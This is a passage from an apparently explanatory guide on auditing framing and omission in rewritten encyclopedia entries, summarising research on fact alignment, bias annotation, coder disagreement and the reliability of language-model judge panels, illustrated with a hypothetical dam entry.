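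Finally, GPT-4 is given the fact and its candidates, each with the two facts that precede it, and classifies whether the fact can be inferred from either candidate. If not, the fact counts as missing from the other version. Embeddings handle negation badly, but this matters less here because they only select the candidates, and GPT-4 makes the final decision from the text itself.

The auditor runs the whole procedure twice, once in each direction, to find both the omissions and the additions.

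Samir and colleagues checked the results against 80 facts per language pair that one of them had labelled by hand. A second author labelled half of these, and the two agreed substantially (kappa of 0.71 and 0.78). The method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.78 and 0.90. When they replaced GPT-4 with an off-the-shelf entailment classifier, the score fell to between 0.27 and 0.52. For English and French, this was worse than random guessing because the classifier hardly ever labelled one fact as following from another.

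Even a good matcher can produce a poor list of omissions if the rewrite is close to its source. Suppose that a rewrite keeps 95 of 100 facts, and that the matcher wrongly rejects one in ten of those it kept. The list will then contain nine or ten false omissions and at most five real ones, so someone has to read it. Samir and colleagues reduce the problem by looking for whole paragraphs whose facts are all missing. If the matcher is wrong about a share ε of the facts it reports as missing, they show that

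probability of k wrong reports ≤ exp(−2(1 − ε)²k)

With ε at 0.1 and k at 5, the formula gives about 3 in 10,000. It assumes that the errors are independent, but they may not be. If the program searches the wrong paragraph of the other version, it will probably miss all five facts at once.

Partial matches are another difficulty. InfoGap counts a fact as present if the other version contains its most important part. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) compared an InfoGap procedure with direct annotation by a language model, and found that the two differed mainly when an English article held only part of the information. For example, the English article on the BMW iX calls it an electric sport utility vehicle but doesn't state that it is a crossover. That omission doesn't affect anyone's reputation, but a framing edit may consist of removing a similar detail. If the dam entry said that Velm Power relocated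 "people", without the figure of 1,200, a lenient matcher would still count the fact as present. A framing audit should therefore record partial matches separately.

### Deciding whom a fact favours

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) introduced BASIL, a collection of news articles about 100 events between 2010 and 2019. Each event has one article from Fox News, one from the *New York Times* and one from the *Huffington Post*. Two annotators read each set of three without being told which outlet had published each article. They marked every passage that tended to affect a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story.

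The annotators distinguished between lexical bias, which comes from wording, and informational bias, which comes from the choice of what to report. One set of articles covered Democratic presidential candidates' demands for the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Fox News article added that several of them also "sought to gather new supporters and their email addresses". The sentence contains no loaded words and would be harmless in an article about campaigning, but here it suggests that the demand was a way to recruit supporters.

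BASIL's annotators marked 1,727 passages, of which 1,249 (72 per cent) showed informational bias and 478 lexical bias. An audit of wording alone would have missed most of the bias they marked. The proportion may differ in encyclopedias, which have less breaking news and fewer quotations. Almost half of the informational bias in BASIL was inside quotations, where an outlet can let someone else express an opinion. So when a model splits a text into facts, it needs to keep "the senator said that..." as a separate fact, because choosing to quote the senator was an editorial decision.

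The annotators seldom marked the same passages at first, with an F1 score between them of 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. But where their passages overlapped, they nearly always agreed on whom the passage was about (kappa of 0.92) and whether it helped or hurt them (0.84). This is encouraging for fact alignment, which provides the list of facts and leaves only whom each one favours to be judged. The overlapping passages were probably the clearest cases, though, so agreement on a full list of facts would be lower.

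Annotators' politics also affected the labels. A liberal annotator might mark a politician's support for an anti-abortion law as negative, though many of that politician's voters would see it as positive. Fan and colleagues dealt with this through discussion. An auditor could instead define the labels by a named party's interests, as the dam example does with "favours the operator", and add a neutral label for facts such as dates and places.

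For their larger analysis, Samir and colleagues had a language model label whole sentences as positive, neutral or negative towards the subject, and gave every fact the label of its sentence. In English, 43 per cent of facts were labelled positive, 49 per cent neutral and 8 per cent negative. Labelling by sentence would fail on the last sentence about the dam, in which inspectors found cracks and the company repaired them, because a negative fact and a positive one would get the same label.

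### Two indices for the dam entry

Once the facts have labels, simple arithmetic shows which way a rewrite leans. The two indices below are illustrations, not published metrics. The retention gap compares how much of each side's material survived:

retention gap = (favourable facts kept ÷ favourable facts in the source) − (unfavourable facts kept ÷ unfavourable facts in the source)

The omission version of the dam entry keeps all four facts that favour Velm Power. Of the four that don't, it keeps the relocation and the discovery of the cracks but drops the budget and the fish. The gap is 4/4 − 2/4, or 0.5. If the model had dropped the flood protection and the compensation instead, the gap would be −0.5, although factual recall would be the same.

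The position gap compares where each side's facts appear. If a text has n facts, the relative position of fact number i is (i − 1) ÷ (n − 1), which is 0 for the first fact and 1 for the last.

position gap = average relative position of unfavourable facts − average relative position of favourable facts

A positive gap means the favourable facts come earlier. In the original dam entry, the gap is 0. In the order version, the favourable facts are in places 1, 2, 4 and 6 and the unfavourable ones in places 3, 5, 7 and 8, so the gap is 0.36.

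| Version of the dam entry | Retention gap | Position gap |
|---|---|---|
| Source | – | 0 |
| Omission | 0.5 | 0 |
| Order | 0 | 0.36 |

Neither index is very useful without the other. For example, the omission version has a position gap of 0 because the remaining facts are still evenly mixed.

The rewrite's position gap also has to be compared with the source's, which is rarely exactly 0. Suppose the source had alternated its four favourable and four unfavourable facts, starting with a favourable one. Its gap would already be 0.14, though few readers would call that order slanted. A rewrite that moved all the favourable facts to the front would raise the gap to 0.57, the highest possible value with four facts of each kind.

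Both indices are unstable when they are calculated from few facts. If a model removed two of the dam's eight facts at random, the retention gap would be 0.5 or −0.5 in 43 per cent of cases. A single short entry can therefore show what changed but can't establish a tendency.

The retention gap also depends on how the facts are written. If the list records who acted, the agency version of the dam entry loses two unfavourable facts and its gap is 0.5, the same as the omission version's. An auditor who sees only the gap might conclude that the model had deleted something, when it had only changed the grammar.

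Additions need a separate count, because the retention gap covers only facts that were in the source. If the rewrite adds that the dam won an engineering prize, the gap stays at 0. The simplest solution is to report how many added facts favour each side. BASIL suggests that additions deserve as much attention as omissions, since a true but tangential addition, like the one about email addresses, can change the impression a story gives.

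### Asking a model what is missing

Aligning every fact takes many calls to a language model. Giving a model both versions and asking what is missing would take far fewer. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when the task is as easy as possible. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and records of changes to computer code, then gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing.

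The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71 per cent. No model scored above 40 per cent on the code. Yet a short program that compares the two versions line by line could solve the whole test. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so an audit that relies on them could miss a careful framing edit that removes only one sentence.

The same models found added text much more easily than deleted text. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and the code, as often as they had deleted lines. Three models tested this way scored about 99.5 per cent on the poems and at least 86 per cent on the code. Their performance on deletions was 56.9 per cent lower on average. The difference may partly be because a *Harry Potter* line stands out in a record of code changes, whereas a framing edit would add something that fits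 in.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, which models use to relate one piece of text to another. A model can attend to an inserted line but has nothing to attend to where a line was deleted. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line" or a row of underlines, and scores rose by more than a third on average. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look.

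These scores are from early 2025, and current systems may do better. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* (2026), a third-party leaderboard, lists a method in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, uses code. The method scores 98.6 per cent on the poems and 100 per cent on the numbers, but only 45 per cent on the code changes. An ordinary comparison program is therefore the practical choice for text that a rewrite has copied word for word. It doesn't help when the model has rephrased every sentence, as is usual in rewrites.

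### Checking for presence instead of absence

A study of medical notes is closer to the auditor's problem, because the notes restate their source in different words. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language-model judge, a model that rates texts in place of a person, can find errors in notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs, each with a verified note and a copy containing one planted error. The copy omitted a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202.

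Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs. In some, they asked the judge only whether the consultation supported the note; in others, they also asked whether anything important was missing. They also varied whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge rated the flawed copy below the verified one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

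Results were worse when the judge was given one note at a time, as it would be in practice. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of those without one, a difference small enough to be chance. Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and optimising the prompt with a program all failed to produce a usable detector. Letting a plain judge reason before answering raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but performance on added content also rose, so the gap between the two didn't close.

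Replacing the open question with a list of closed ones raised the score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.79 on a set of 151 pairs. A model first lists the facts established in the consultation, without seeing the note, then marks each fact as "present" or "absent" in the note. When the judge received a list of facts but still gave one overall score, it reached only 0.63, so most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts.

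This procedure is fact alignment in one direction, from source to rewrite. It resembles the way Fox and colleagues built their test, which could have given it an unfair advantage. They answer that a cruder method with different prompts did about as well. They also selected ten cases in which the procedure and an ordinary judge disagreed, and report that a physician agreed with the procedure in all ten. The physician was a co-author but did not know which method had produced which verdict.

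Averaging the verdicts on individual facts can hide an omission. The verified notes contained 95.3 per cent of the listed facts on average, and the notes with an omission contained 92.9 per cent, because one missing fact hardly changes an average over about 38 facts. Fox and colleagues therefore flagged a note if any fact graded critical was absent. At the same rate of false alarms, this rule caught 20.6 per cent of the omissions, compared with 7.6 per cent for the average. Factual recall is also an average, so an auditor should keep the list of missing facts as well as the percentage.

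On the full test set, the rule caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check each one, and allowed it to reason, caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent, at about a tenth of the cost. Neither method is close to solving the problem. When Fox and colleagues applied both to 261 notes from commercial products without adjusting the thresholds, false alarms rose to 22.4 per cent for the rule and 44.2 per cent for the prompt, because real notes leave out many small things.

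A score based on how many source facts are present barely changes when a note adds something false, and it did worse on added and altered content than all eight simple designs. An auditor of rewrites therefore has to check both whether the source's facts appear in the rewrite and whether the rewrite's facts appear in the source.

### Why omissions are hard to judge

Omission is harder to audit than loaded wording, which is visible in the rewrite, or reordering, which removes nothing. This is partly because every shorter text has to leave something out, so an auditor with a complete list of the missing facts would still have to decide which of them matter. For example, a summary that keeps two of the four favourable facts about the dam and two of the four unfavourable ones leaves out half the entry without favouring either side.

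Samir and colleagues' results for 2,700 biographies show how misleading the raw amount can be. The median share of English facts that also appear in Russian is 23 per cent, while the median share of Russian facts that also appear in English is 66 per cent. The English biographies contain much more that the other editions lack, so this difference doesn't mean that Russian editors suppress information. When the subject is Russian, the two medians are closer, at 29 and 44 per cent, since editors tend to write more about people from their own country.

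Samir and colleagues separate selective omission from brevity by using neutral facts as the baseline. If a Russian biography contains 30 per cent of the neutral facts in the English one, it should also contain about 30 per cent of the positive facts. They test whether it contains significantly fewer. Among biographies of LGBT people, they found 274 in which the Russian version lacked an unusually large share of the positive facts in the English version, and 105 in which the reverse was true. An auditor of rewrites can use the same test if the source has enough neutral facts.

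Individual cases show why the baseline is needed. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* describes a Russian biography of the writer Hugh Walpole that omits many of his achievements and two favourable books about him. That biography is much shorter than the English one, so brevity could explain some of the omissions. The French biography of Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who leaked military documents, reports that the politician Ron Paul praised her for doing more for peace than President Obama. The English biography is longer but leaves this out, so brevity can't explain the omission. Even this doesn't show bias, since editors may have had good reasons to consider one politician's remark unimportant.

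Deciding what is important requires a standard from outside the text. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) note in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* that all answers are finite and "must omit something". They used public expectations as the standard to test whether language models leave religion out of their answers to everyday moral questions. They asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect some religious content in answers to a range of questions, then compared those expectations with the answers of 27 models. The models mentioned religion less than people expected in every category.

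That result comes partly from the design, because Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest mismatch. The choice of standard is also open to dispute, since a survey in another country would have given different expectations, and popular expectation is a poor guide to what an encyclopedia should include.

Other researchers have used different standards. Fan and colleagues' annotators checked the other two articles about the same event and treated a detail as probably relevant if another outlet had reported it. Fox and colleagues graded each fact by how much its loss would matter to a patient. When two models graded importance without instructions, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa of 0.18). A different pair of models, given written criteria, reached 0.66. Criteria are easier to agree on in medicine, because most clinicians would agree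 that a missing allergy is serious, whereas engineers and fishermen might write quite different criteria for the dam.

Comparing a rewrite with its source can't detect the omission of facts that the source never contained. If the original dam entry had left out a fatal accident during construction, a rewrite that also left it out would have a retention gap of 0. The same problem arises when a model writes an entry from scratch, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

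Finding such facts requires other accounts of the same subject. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for news. Its system collects similar articles from the preceding days, and a language model compares passages and suggests why the target article might have left something out, for example "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". *Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model write the missing fact itself. In the paper's example, an article reports a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. Other reports from the time state that only two officers were on duty and that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings.

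Both systems improved the detection of misinformation. Li and colleagues' version scored 2.56 points higher than the best earlier method of this type on English posts and articles, and 2.84 points higher on Chinese ones. But these scores only measure how well the system labelled whole articles as misinformation, so they don't show whether the facts it listed were really missing or relevant. For an encyclopedia, the other accounts could be editions in other languages. *WikiGap* (2025) uses InfoGap in this way to show readers what English Wikipedia lacks. An auditor would still need to decide which of the extra facts belong in the entry, and could easily introduce a slant by choosing which accounts to compare.

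### Leads, space and headings

A rewrite can also keep every fact but change how noticeable each one is. The position gap measures some of this, but it gives the same weight to a move from seventh place to eighth as to a move from first to second. Many readers never get past the lead section, the part of an entry before its first heading, so it is worth measuring separately. The auditor can do this by recalculating the retention gap, counting only the facts in each version's lead.

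Suppose the dam entry's lead is its first two sentences. In the source, the lead contains one favourable fact (the electricity) and one unfavourable fact (the budget), so its gap is 0. In the order version, the lead contains two of the four favourable facts (the electricity and the flood protection) and none of the unfavourable ones, so its gap is 0.5.

However, checking only the lead would be a mistake. In BASIL, biased wording was concentrated in the first quarter of articles, perhaps because outlets use strong language to attract readers, while biased choices of information were spread evenly throughout. This pattern may not carry over to encyclopedia entries, which are structured differently from news articles, but it gives no reason to expect tendentious additions near the top. The important sentences may also be elsewhere. *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023) trains a model to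 detect political bias from an article's organisation, and the model itself identifies the main sentences.

Another measure is each side's share of the words. In the original dam entry, the favourable facts take up 30 of the 64 words, or 47 per cent. Suppose that a rewrite changes only the sentence about floods:

> Flood damage in the areas downstream of the dam has fallen by half since the time when the dam first opened.

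The sentence has grown from 9 words to 21 without any new information, and the favourable share of the entry has risen to 55 per cent. The retention gap and the position gap are both still 0. A word count is crude, because padding can also make a point harder to notice, but an auditor can use a large change in one side's share to decide which passages to read.

Repeating a fact also gives it more space, but fact alignment tends to miss this. A matcher that only checks whether a fact is present gives the same result whether the rewrite mentions it once or four times. Removing one mention of a repeated fact is harder to detect. In the medical notes, Fox and colleagues found that 32 per cent of the facts appeared in more than one place. In 57 of their test cases, they deleted the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. Their rule for critical facts detected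 none of these deletions, and the single prompt detected four.

In 55 of the 61 such pairs that Fox and colleagues built, the surviving statement was under a different heading. This may matter little to a doctor, as long as the fact is somewhere in the note, but in an encyclopedia it could significantly change the emphasis. If a rewrite removed the relocation of 1,200 people from the lead and left it in a late section on local history, every fact would still be present. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately instead of the whole text, but they did not test this. An auditor could check sections this way by recording how often each fact appears in each version and under which headings.

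Headings can also change what a sentence means. In a related audit that Fox and colleagues describe, two of three commercial products recorded a physical examination in their notes on telephone consultations. The products had listed patients' statements as examination findings, which a later reader would take as a clinician's observations. In an encyclopedia, a heading such as "Allegations" casts doubt on every sentence below it, even if the sentences stay the same.

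So a comparison of headings should cover both their wording and the facts placed under them. It isn't always clear which side a new heading helps. If a rewrite grouped the budget, the relocation and the fish under "Criticism", readers would see from the table of contents that the dam had critics. But the heading would also present three plain facts as opponents' opinions, and readers who wanted only the basics could skip all three.

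## Can people and language models judge framing reliably?

Software can match facts between the original and the rewrite and count words, but a person or a language model has to judge whom a new heading helps, or whether "invested" flatters a company. Researchers usually treat trained people's labels as the correct answers and score software against them, but trained people often disagree about framing. Language models tend to agree with one another more closely, partly because they make the same mistakes.

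### How far trained coders agree

Framing researchers have traditionally written a separate list of frames for each issue, which makes it hard to compare coverage of, say, immigration and smoking. *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) instead uses 15 categories meant to fit any political issue. They include economics, morality, public opinion, crime and punishment, and a category for anything that fits nowhere else. Nineteen students read articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage from 13 American newspapers, marked the passages that pointed to a frame, and chose one primary frame for each article.

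In one of the articles, a 2006 *Denver Post* editorial about immigration, two coders agreed exactly on which passages used an economic frame. But they disagreed about a paragraph saying that critics of illegal immigration have good arguments for stricter policies. One labelled it policy prescription and the other public opinion, and both readings are reasonable. Card and colleagues treat much of the disagreement between coders as useful information about how different audiences may read the same text.

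They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but also works for more than two coders. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the exact passages, alpha was only 0.08 to 0.23, depending on the issue. This measure is harsh because it squares the length of any text that only one coder marked. In the editorial, both coders marked a reference to cultural identity, but one started the passage 50 characters earlier, which added 2,500 (50 squared) to their disagreement.

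Agreement on the primary frame was much higher, and it improved on the immigration articles after better guidelines and more feedback. In the last stage, coders who disagreed on the primary frame met to discuss it. To test this procedure, Card and colleagues had a second pair of coders settle the same disagreements, and alpha between the two pairs' results was 0.78. That figure somewhat overstates the procedure's reliability, because articles on which the first pair had agreed from the start automatically counted as agreement between the pairs, and the second pair could see the first pair's original choices.

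These categories describe what a passage is about, but not which side it favours. The editorial's remark that some economists see a net gain from immigration and others a net loss would count as economic even if it mentioned only the gain or only the loss. In the dam entry, replacing "spent" with "invested" wouldn't change the category. An auditor could use the categories to notice that a rewrite had turned an entry about public health into one about costs, but would need another method to find out which side the change favoured.

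In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) asked coders the narrower question of whether the wording of a single sentence is biased. Their dataset, BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts), contains 3,700 sentences on 12 controversial topics from 14 American news outlets. The coders were master's students, whom the researchers defined as experts because they had at least six months' experience in the field and had been trained with detailed guidelines and weekly discussions.

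Eight experts labelled 1,700 sentences that online workers had already labelled for an earlier dataset. Agreement (alpha) was 0.39 among the experts and 0.21 among the workers. By majority vote, the experts labelled 44 per cent of the sentences biased and the workers 60 per cent. Training therefore seems to help, but 0.39 is still low for labels that other researchers use as correct answers.

Majority voting hides this disagreement. The eight experts split evenly on 9 per cent of the sentences. When five of them labelled the full set, every sentence had a majority only because five people can't split evenly. Their alpha was almost the same, at 0.40. A sentence that three of the five experts call biased gets the same label as one that all five call biased, so an auditor should keep the vote counts as well as the labels. BABE also covers only word choice, so a classifier that reproduced its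 labels perfectly could still miss omissions and reordering.

### Opposite sides, opposite slants

Some of the disagreement between coders comes from their politics. According to *MBIC* (2021), the source of the online workers' labels, agreement was higher among people with similar political views. People with opposing views may even see opposite slants in the same text, as in the hostile media effect, where partisans on both sides tend to see the same coverage as biased against them.

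In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Much of the coverage was about Israel's responsibility. The students rated it from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students gave it 6.7, so each group saw the same coverage as biased against its own side.

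The two groups partly judged the same content by different standards. Partisans who believe that the evidence strongly favours their side will find even-handed coverage unfair. The groups also reported seeing different content. Pro-Arab students estimated that 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students estimated 16 per cent. The groups still disagreed about fairness after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for this difference, so both explanations seem to apply.

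This problem affects any measure that depends on labelling facts by whom they favour, including the retention gap. It may be smaller for the retention gap, because a coder can label each fact with the text in view, whereas the students gave overall estimates after watching the programmes.

Choosing better-informed coders wouldn't necessarily help, because partisans who considered themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. Neutral coders aren't a safe standard either, since Vallone and colleagues caution that neutral viewers aren't necessarily more accurate. The neutral students gave an average rating of 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli view, but the more knowledgeable among them were about midway between the two camps.

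The make-up of a panel can therefore determine its verdict. The study included 68 pro-Israeli and 27 pro-Arab students. Averaging all 95 partisan ratings gives about 4.0, which suggests a bias against Israel. Giving the two groups equal weight raises the average to 4.8, or almost fair. Neither average measures how biased the coverage was. An auditor should recruit coders from both sides and report their labels separately. If the dam's operator and the displaced villagers both thought that a rewrite favored the operator more than the original did, this would be better evidence than a majority vote.

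Asking which of two versions is more favourable may also reduce the effect, because a partisan who finds both hostile can still say which is more hostile.

Not every topic produces the effect. Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues ran a test after the 1980 presidential election, using articles about it, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, because few participants still cared much about the election. *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, a review of later studies, reports that the effect is strongest when the issue is divisive, the reader is deeply involved, and the text seems to reach a large and vulnerable audience. An encyclopedia entry on a disputed subject could easily meet all three conditions.

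The name of the source also affects how people judge framing. In *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022) ran two experiments, on police conduct and Covid-19 rules, with about 1,600 people in total. Partisans saw neutral coverage as biased when it came from an outlet on the opposing political side. Coders should therefore not know whether an entry comes from Wikipedia or Grokipedia. Card and colleagues took a similar precaution by removing the source, author and date from every article.

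### How the definition of bias changes the labels

Even coders with the same politics will give different labels if they define bias differently. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that measures this. They recruited 354 Americans to rate news articles from a pool of 300 for four kinds of bias: linguistic, gender, political and context bias. For each kind, they wrote three definitions based on different research traditions, each in a short and a long version. Each participant saw only one definition of each kind of bias.

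The definitions of linguistic bias match two of the devices in the dam entry. The first covers loaded words, such as saying police "crushed a mob" instead of dispersing a crowd. The second covers grammar that hides who acted, such as "Disability benefits were cut by 8%". The third covers demeaning labels for people. On a scale from 1 to 6, the same pool of articles averaged 3.77 under the first definition, 3.40 under the second and 2.97 under the third. Adding explanation and examples to a definition made much less difference than changing the definition.

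Even so, the choice of definition explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of linguistic bias, and less for the other kinds of bias. People given the same definition often disagreed about the same article. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.18 for context bias, which includes omission. Readers with only one article to go on may have had little way of knowing what it left out.

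The participants' politics had almost no effect on their ratings, which seems to contradict the hostile media effect. This is possibly because the scale measured the strength of the bias but not its direction. On the Beirut scale, the two camps' averages were 2.1 and 1.7 points away from fair in opposite directions, so a question about strength alone would have made them appear to nearly agree. An auditor who wants to detect partisan disagreement needs to ask raters which side the text favours.

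Wessel and colleagues gave the same task to four language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller open models. With one exception, changing the definition shifted the models' ratings more than people's, typically 1.3 to 4 times as much. For linguistic bias, GPT-4o's average rating moved by up to 1.47 points, compared with about 0.8 for people. The models seem to follow a definition's wording more literally than people, who also rely on their own idea of bias. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, so it did not indicate that a rating depended on the definition.

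A literal judge can be useful if the definition covers exactly what the auditor wants to find. But a judge given only the definition about loaded words might approve the agency version of the dam entry, which uses almost the same words as the source. Wessel and colleagues recommend using at least two definitions, publishing their exact wording and reporting how much the results vary.

GPT-4o and Claude also agreed with each other much more than with people. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, while correlations between models and people were between 0.26 and 0.51. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence of agreement with people. The low correlations with people don't prove that the models were wrong, because individual human ratings were too inconsistent for anything to match them closely.

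### Calibrating a jury of language models

Pastorino and Moosavi's *Frame In, Frame Out* shows how an auditor can use human labels to correct a panel of models. They collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, produced by 27 systems. A panel of three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) labelled the summaries. A summary counted as framed if it presented the article through an identifiable interpretation, for example by assigning blame or emphasising some facts over others.

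The jury agreed substantially with the expert labels (a kappa of about 0.62), but one linguist made most of those labels, so the study can't show how far two experts working separately would have agreed. Pastorino and Moosavi adjust the jury's results with the shares that the experts judged to be framed, 0.778 of the summaries that the jury called framed and 0.163 of the rest:

calibrated rate = 0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p)

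Here p is the share of summaries that the jury calls framed. If the jury labels 60 per cent of a system's summaries as framed, the calibrated rate is 0.778 × 0.6 + 0.163 × 0.4, or about 53 per cent. The correction lowers high rates, raises low ones and shrinks the differences between systems. Two systems with jury rates of 60 and 40 per cent end up 12 points apart instead of 20.

The formula works only if the jury is equally reliable on every group of texts, which is unlikely when framing is much rarer in some groups. Suppose a jury flags 80 per cent of framed texts and 20 per cent of the others. If half of all texts are framed, 80 per cent of its flags are correct. If only 10 of every 100 entries in an encyclopedia are framed, the jury would flag 8 of those and 18 of the other 90, so only 31 per cent of its flags would be correct. From that jury rate of 26 per cent, the formula would give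 a calibrated rate of 32 per cent, more than three times the true one. An auditor therefore needs expert labels for the same kind of text as the audit covers.

With this correction, larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often framed more of their summaries than the BBC's human writers did. Human summaries were framed least often in health and science, at 31 per cent, and most often in political news, at about 53 per cent. Many larger models exceeded the human rate in health and science, and nearly all exceeded it in political news. Smaller models such as BART often framed fewer summaries than the human writers, but their summaries were sometimes too poor to convey a frame.

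Within the same family of models, larger versions framed slightly less, but size alone doesn't explain the difference. Models given extra training on BBC summaries also framed less than their base versions, by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points. This training may have taught them the BBC's restrained style, though the comparison doesn't test this directly.

The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between models, because all 320 summaries with expert labels came from models. If the jury made different mistakes on human writing, the correction would not remove them. The systems also predate 2025, so the rates are not a guide to current models. The study counts frames without recording which side they favour or whether the original article already contained them. A summary that repeated a slanted article's framing would therefore count as framed, even though it had not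 changed that framing.

### What several judges can and can't add

Using several judges reduces the effect of one model's peculiarities. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among many fairly accurate judges would almost always be right. But judges that make the same mistakes add less information than their number suggests. A standard estimate of how many independent judges a panel is worth is

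effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, ten judges are worth ten, and if r is 1, they are worth one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would together have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases.

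*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. It compared ten judges made from five small open models with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). The leading models were much more accurate, at about 92 per cent on one test set, but they shared more of their remaining errors.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
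|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Neither study tested framing, so the correlations could be higher or lower for framing judgments. One audit of Grokipedia's entries on politicians used four judges. If Kohli's figure applied to framing, that panel would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges.

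Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem, because models from the same family shared only slightly more errors in Kohli's study than models from different ones. New prompts made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason before answering increased the correlation. More sophisticated voting methods recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy. Hossain and colleagues got a higher effective number, 3.8, by mixing leading and small models, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models on the same test set.

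An auditor should also count each encyclopedia entry as one observation, however many judges vote on it. If ten judges read 100 entries, that makes 100 observations, not 1,000. On one set of questions, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 79 per cent of samples when they treated all votes as independent, but in only 52 per cent when they counted each pair of responses once.

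A panel is least useful when all its members miss the same errors. If each judge is poor at noticing omissions, as the judges of medical notes were, they may unanimously approve a rewrite that has dropped the budget and the fish. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses a similar problem with false claims by sending risky approvals for a further check against evidence. For omissions, an auditor can check the rewrite against the list of source facts, even when the judges all agree.

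### Blind comparisons, definitions and expert labels

An auditor should also remove the encyclopedias' names and any labels such as "original" and "rewrite", because information about a text's source can change how language models judge it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to rate statements with and without a named source. The models agreed closely with one another when no source was named. When the statements were attributed to Chinese people, every model agreed with the statements less, and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner showed a particularly large drop.

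The order of the texts can also affect the result. When Kohli had the nine models compare pairs of answers, all of them leaned towards the answer labelled A, although the prompt included a warning against this. The usual remedy is to show each pair twice, swapping the order, and to accept a verdict only if the judge picks the same text both times. A judge that always chose whichever version of the dam entry came first would pick a different version each time, and the auditor could discard its answers.

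Swapping the order of the two versions doesn't remove a judge's preference for the text itself. If a judge mistakes smooth, confident prose for neutrality, it will choose the smoother version in either position. Hiding who wrote each version may not be enough either, because the style can reveal which one a model wrote. A blind comparison can show which version is more favourable to someone, but not which one is fair.

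A written definition of framing makes the task clearer and lets other auditors repeat it. Writing a definition down doesn't make it the right one, and a longer definition is still incomplete if it doesn't cover omission or agency. The auditor could run a separate comparison for each framing device, but that wouldn't help a judge that doesn't notice the device.

Of these safeguards, only expert labels can reveal an error that all the judges share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges have in common. These estimates can correct an overall rate, but they can't identify the individual entries the judges got wrong, such as the roughly one in six summaries in Pastorino and Moosavi's data that the jury labeled unframed but were framed.

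The labels also reflect the experts' politics and blind spots. If the experts read only the rewrite, they may miss the same omissions as the models, and the calibration will make the jury look more reliable than it is. Even careful experts can't reveal a blind spot in the jury if their sample contains no examples of the framing shifts it misses. An auditor can make sure the sample includes some by planting framing shifts in some of the texts and recording where they are.

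## How many planted framing edits do models find and undo?

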